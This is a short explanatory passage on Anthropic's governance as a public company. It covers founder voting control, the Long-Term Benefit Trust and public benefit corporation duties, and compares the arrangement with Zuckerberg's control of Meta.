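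Public shareholders will have little say in how Anthropic is run. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its leaders therefore have more freedom than most chief executives to decide whether to spend money on safety or delay a profitable model. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that ordinary investors have to trust the founders to do the right thing. Zuckerberg has had similar control of Meta since it went public, and he used it both to cut viral video and to keep Instagram short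 of engineers.
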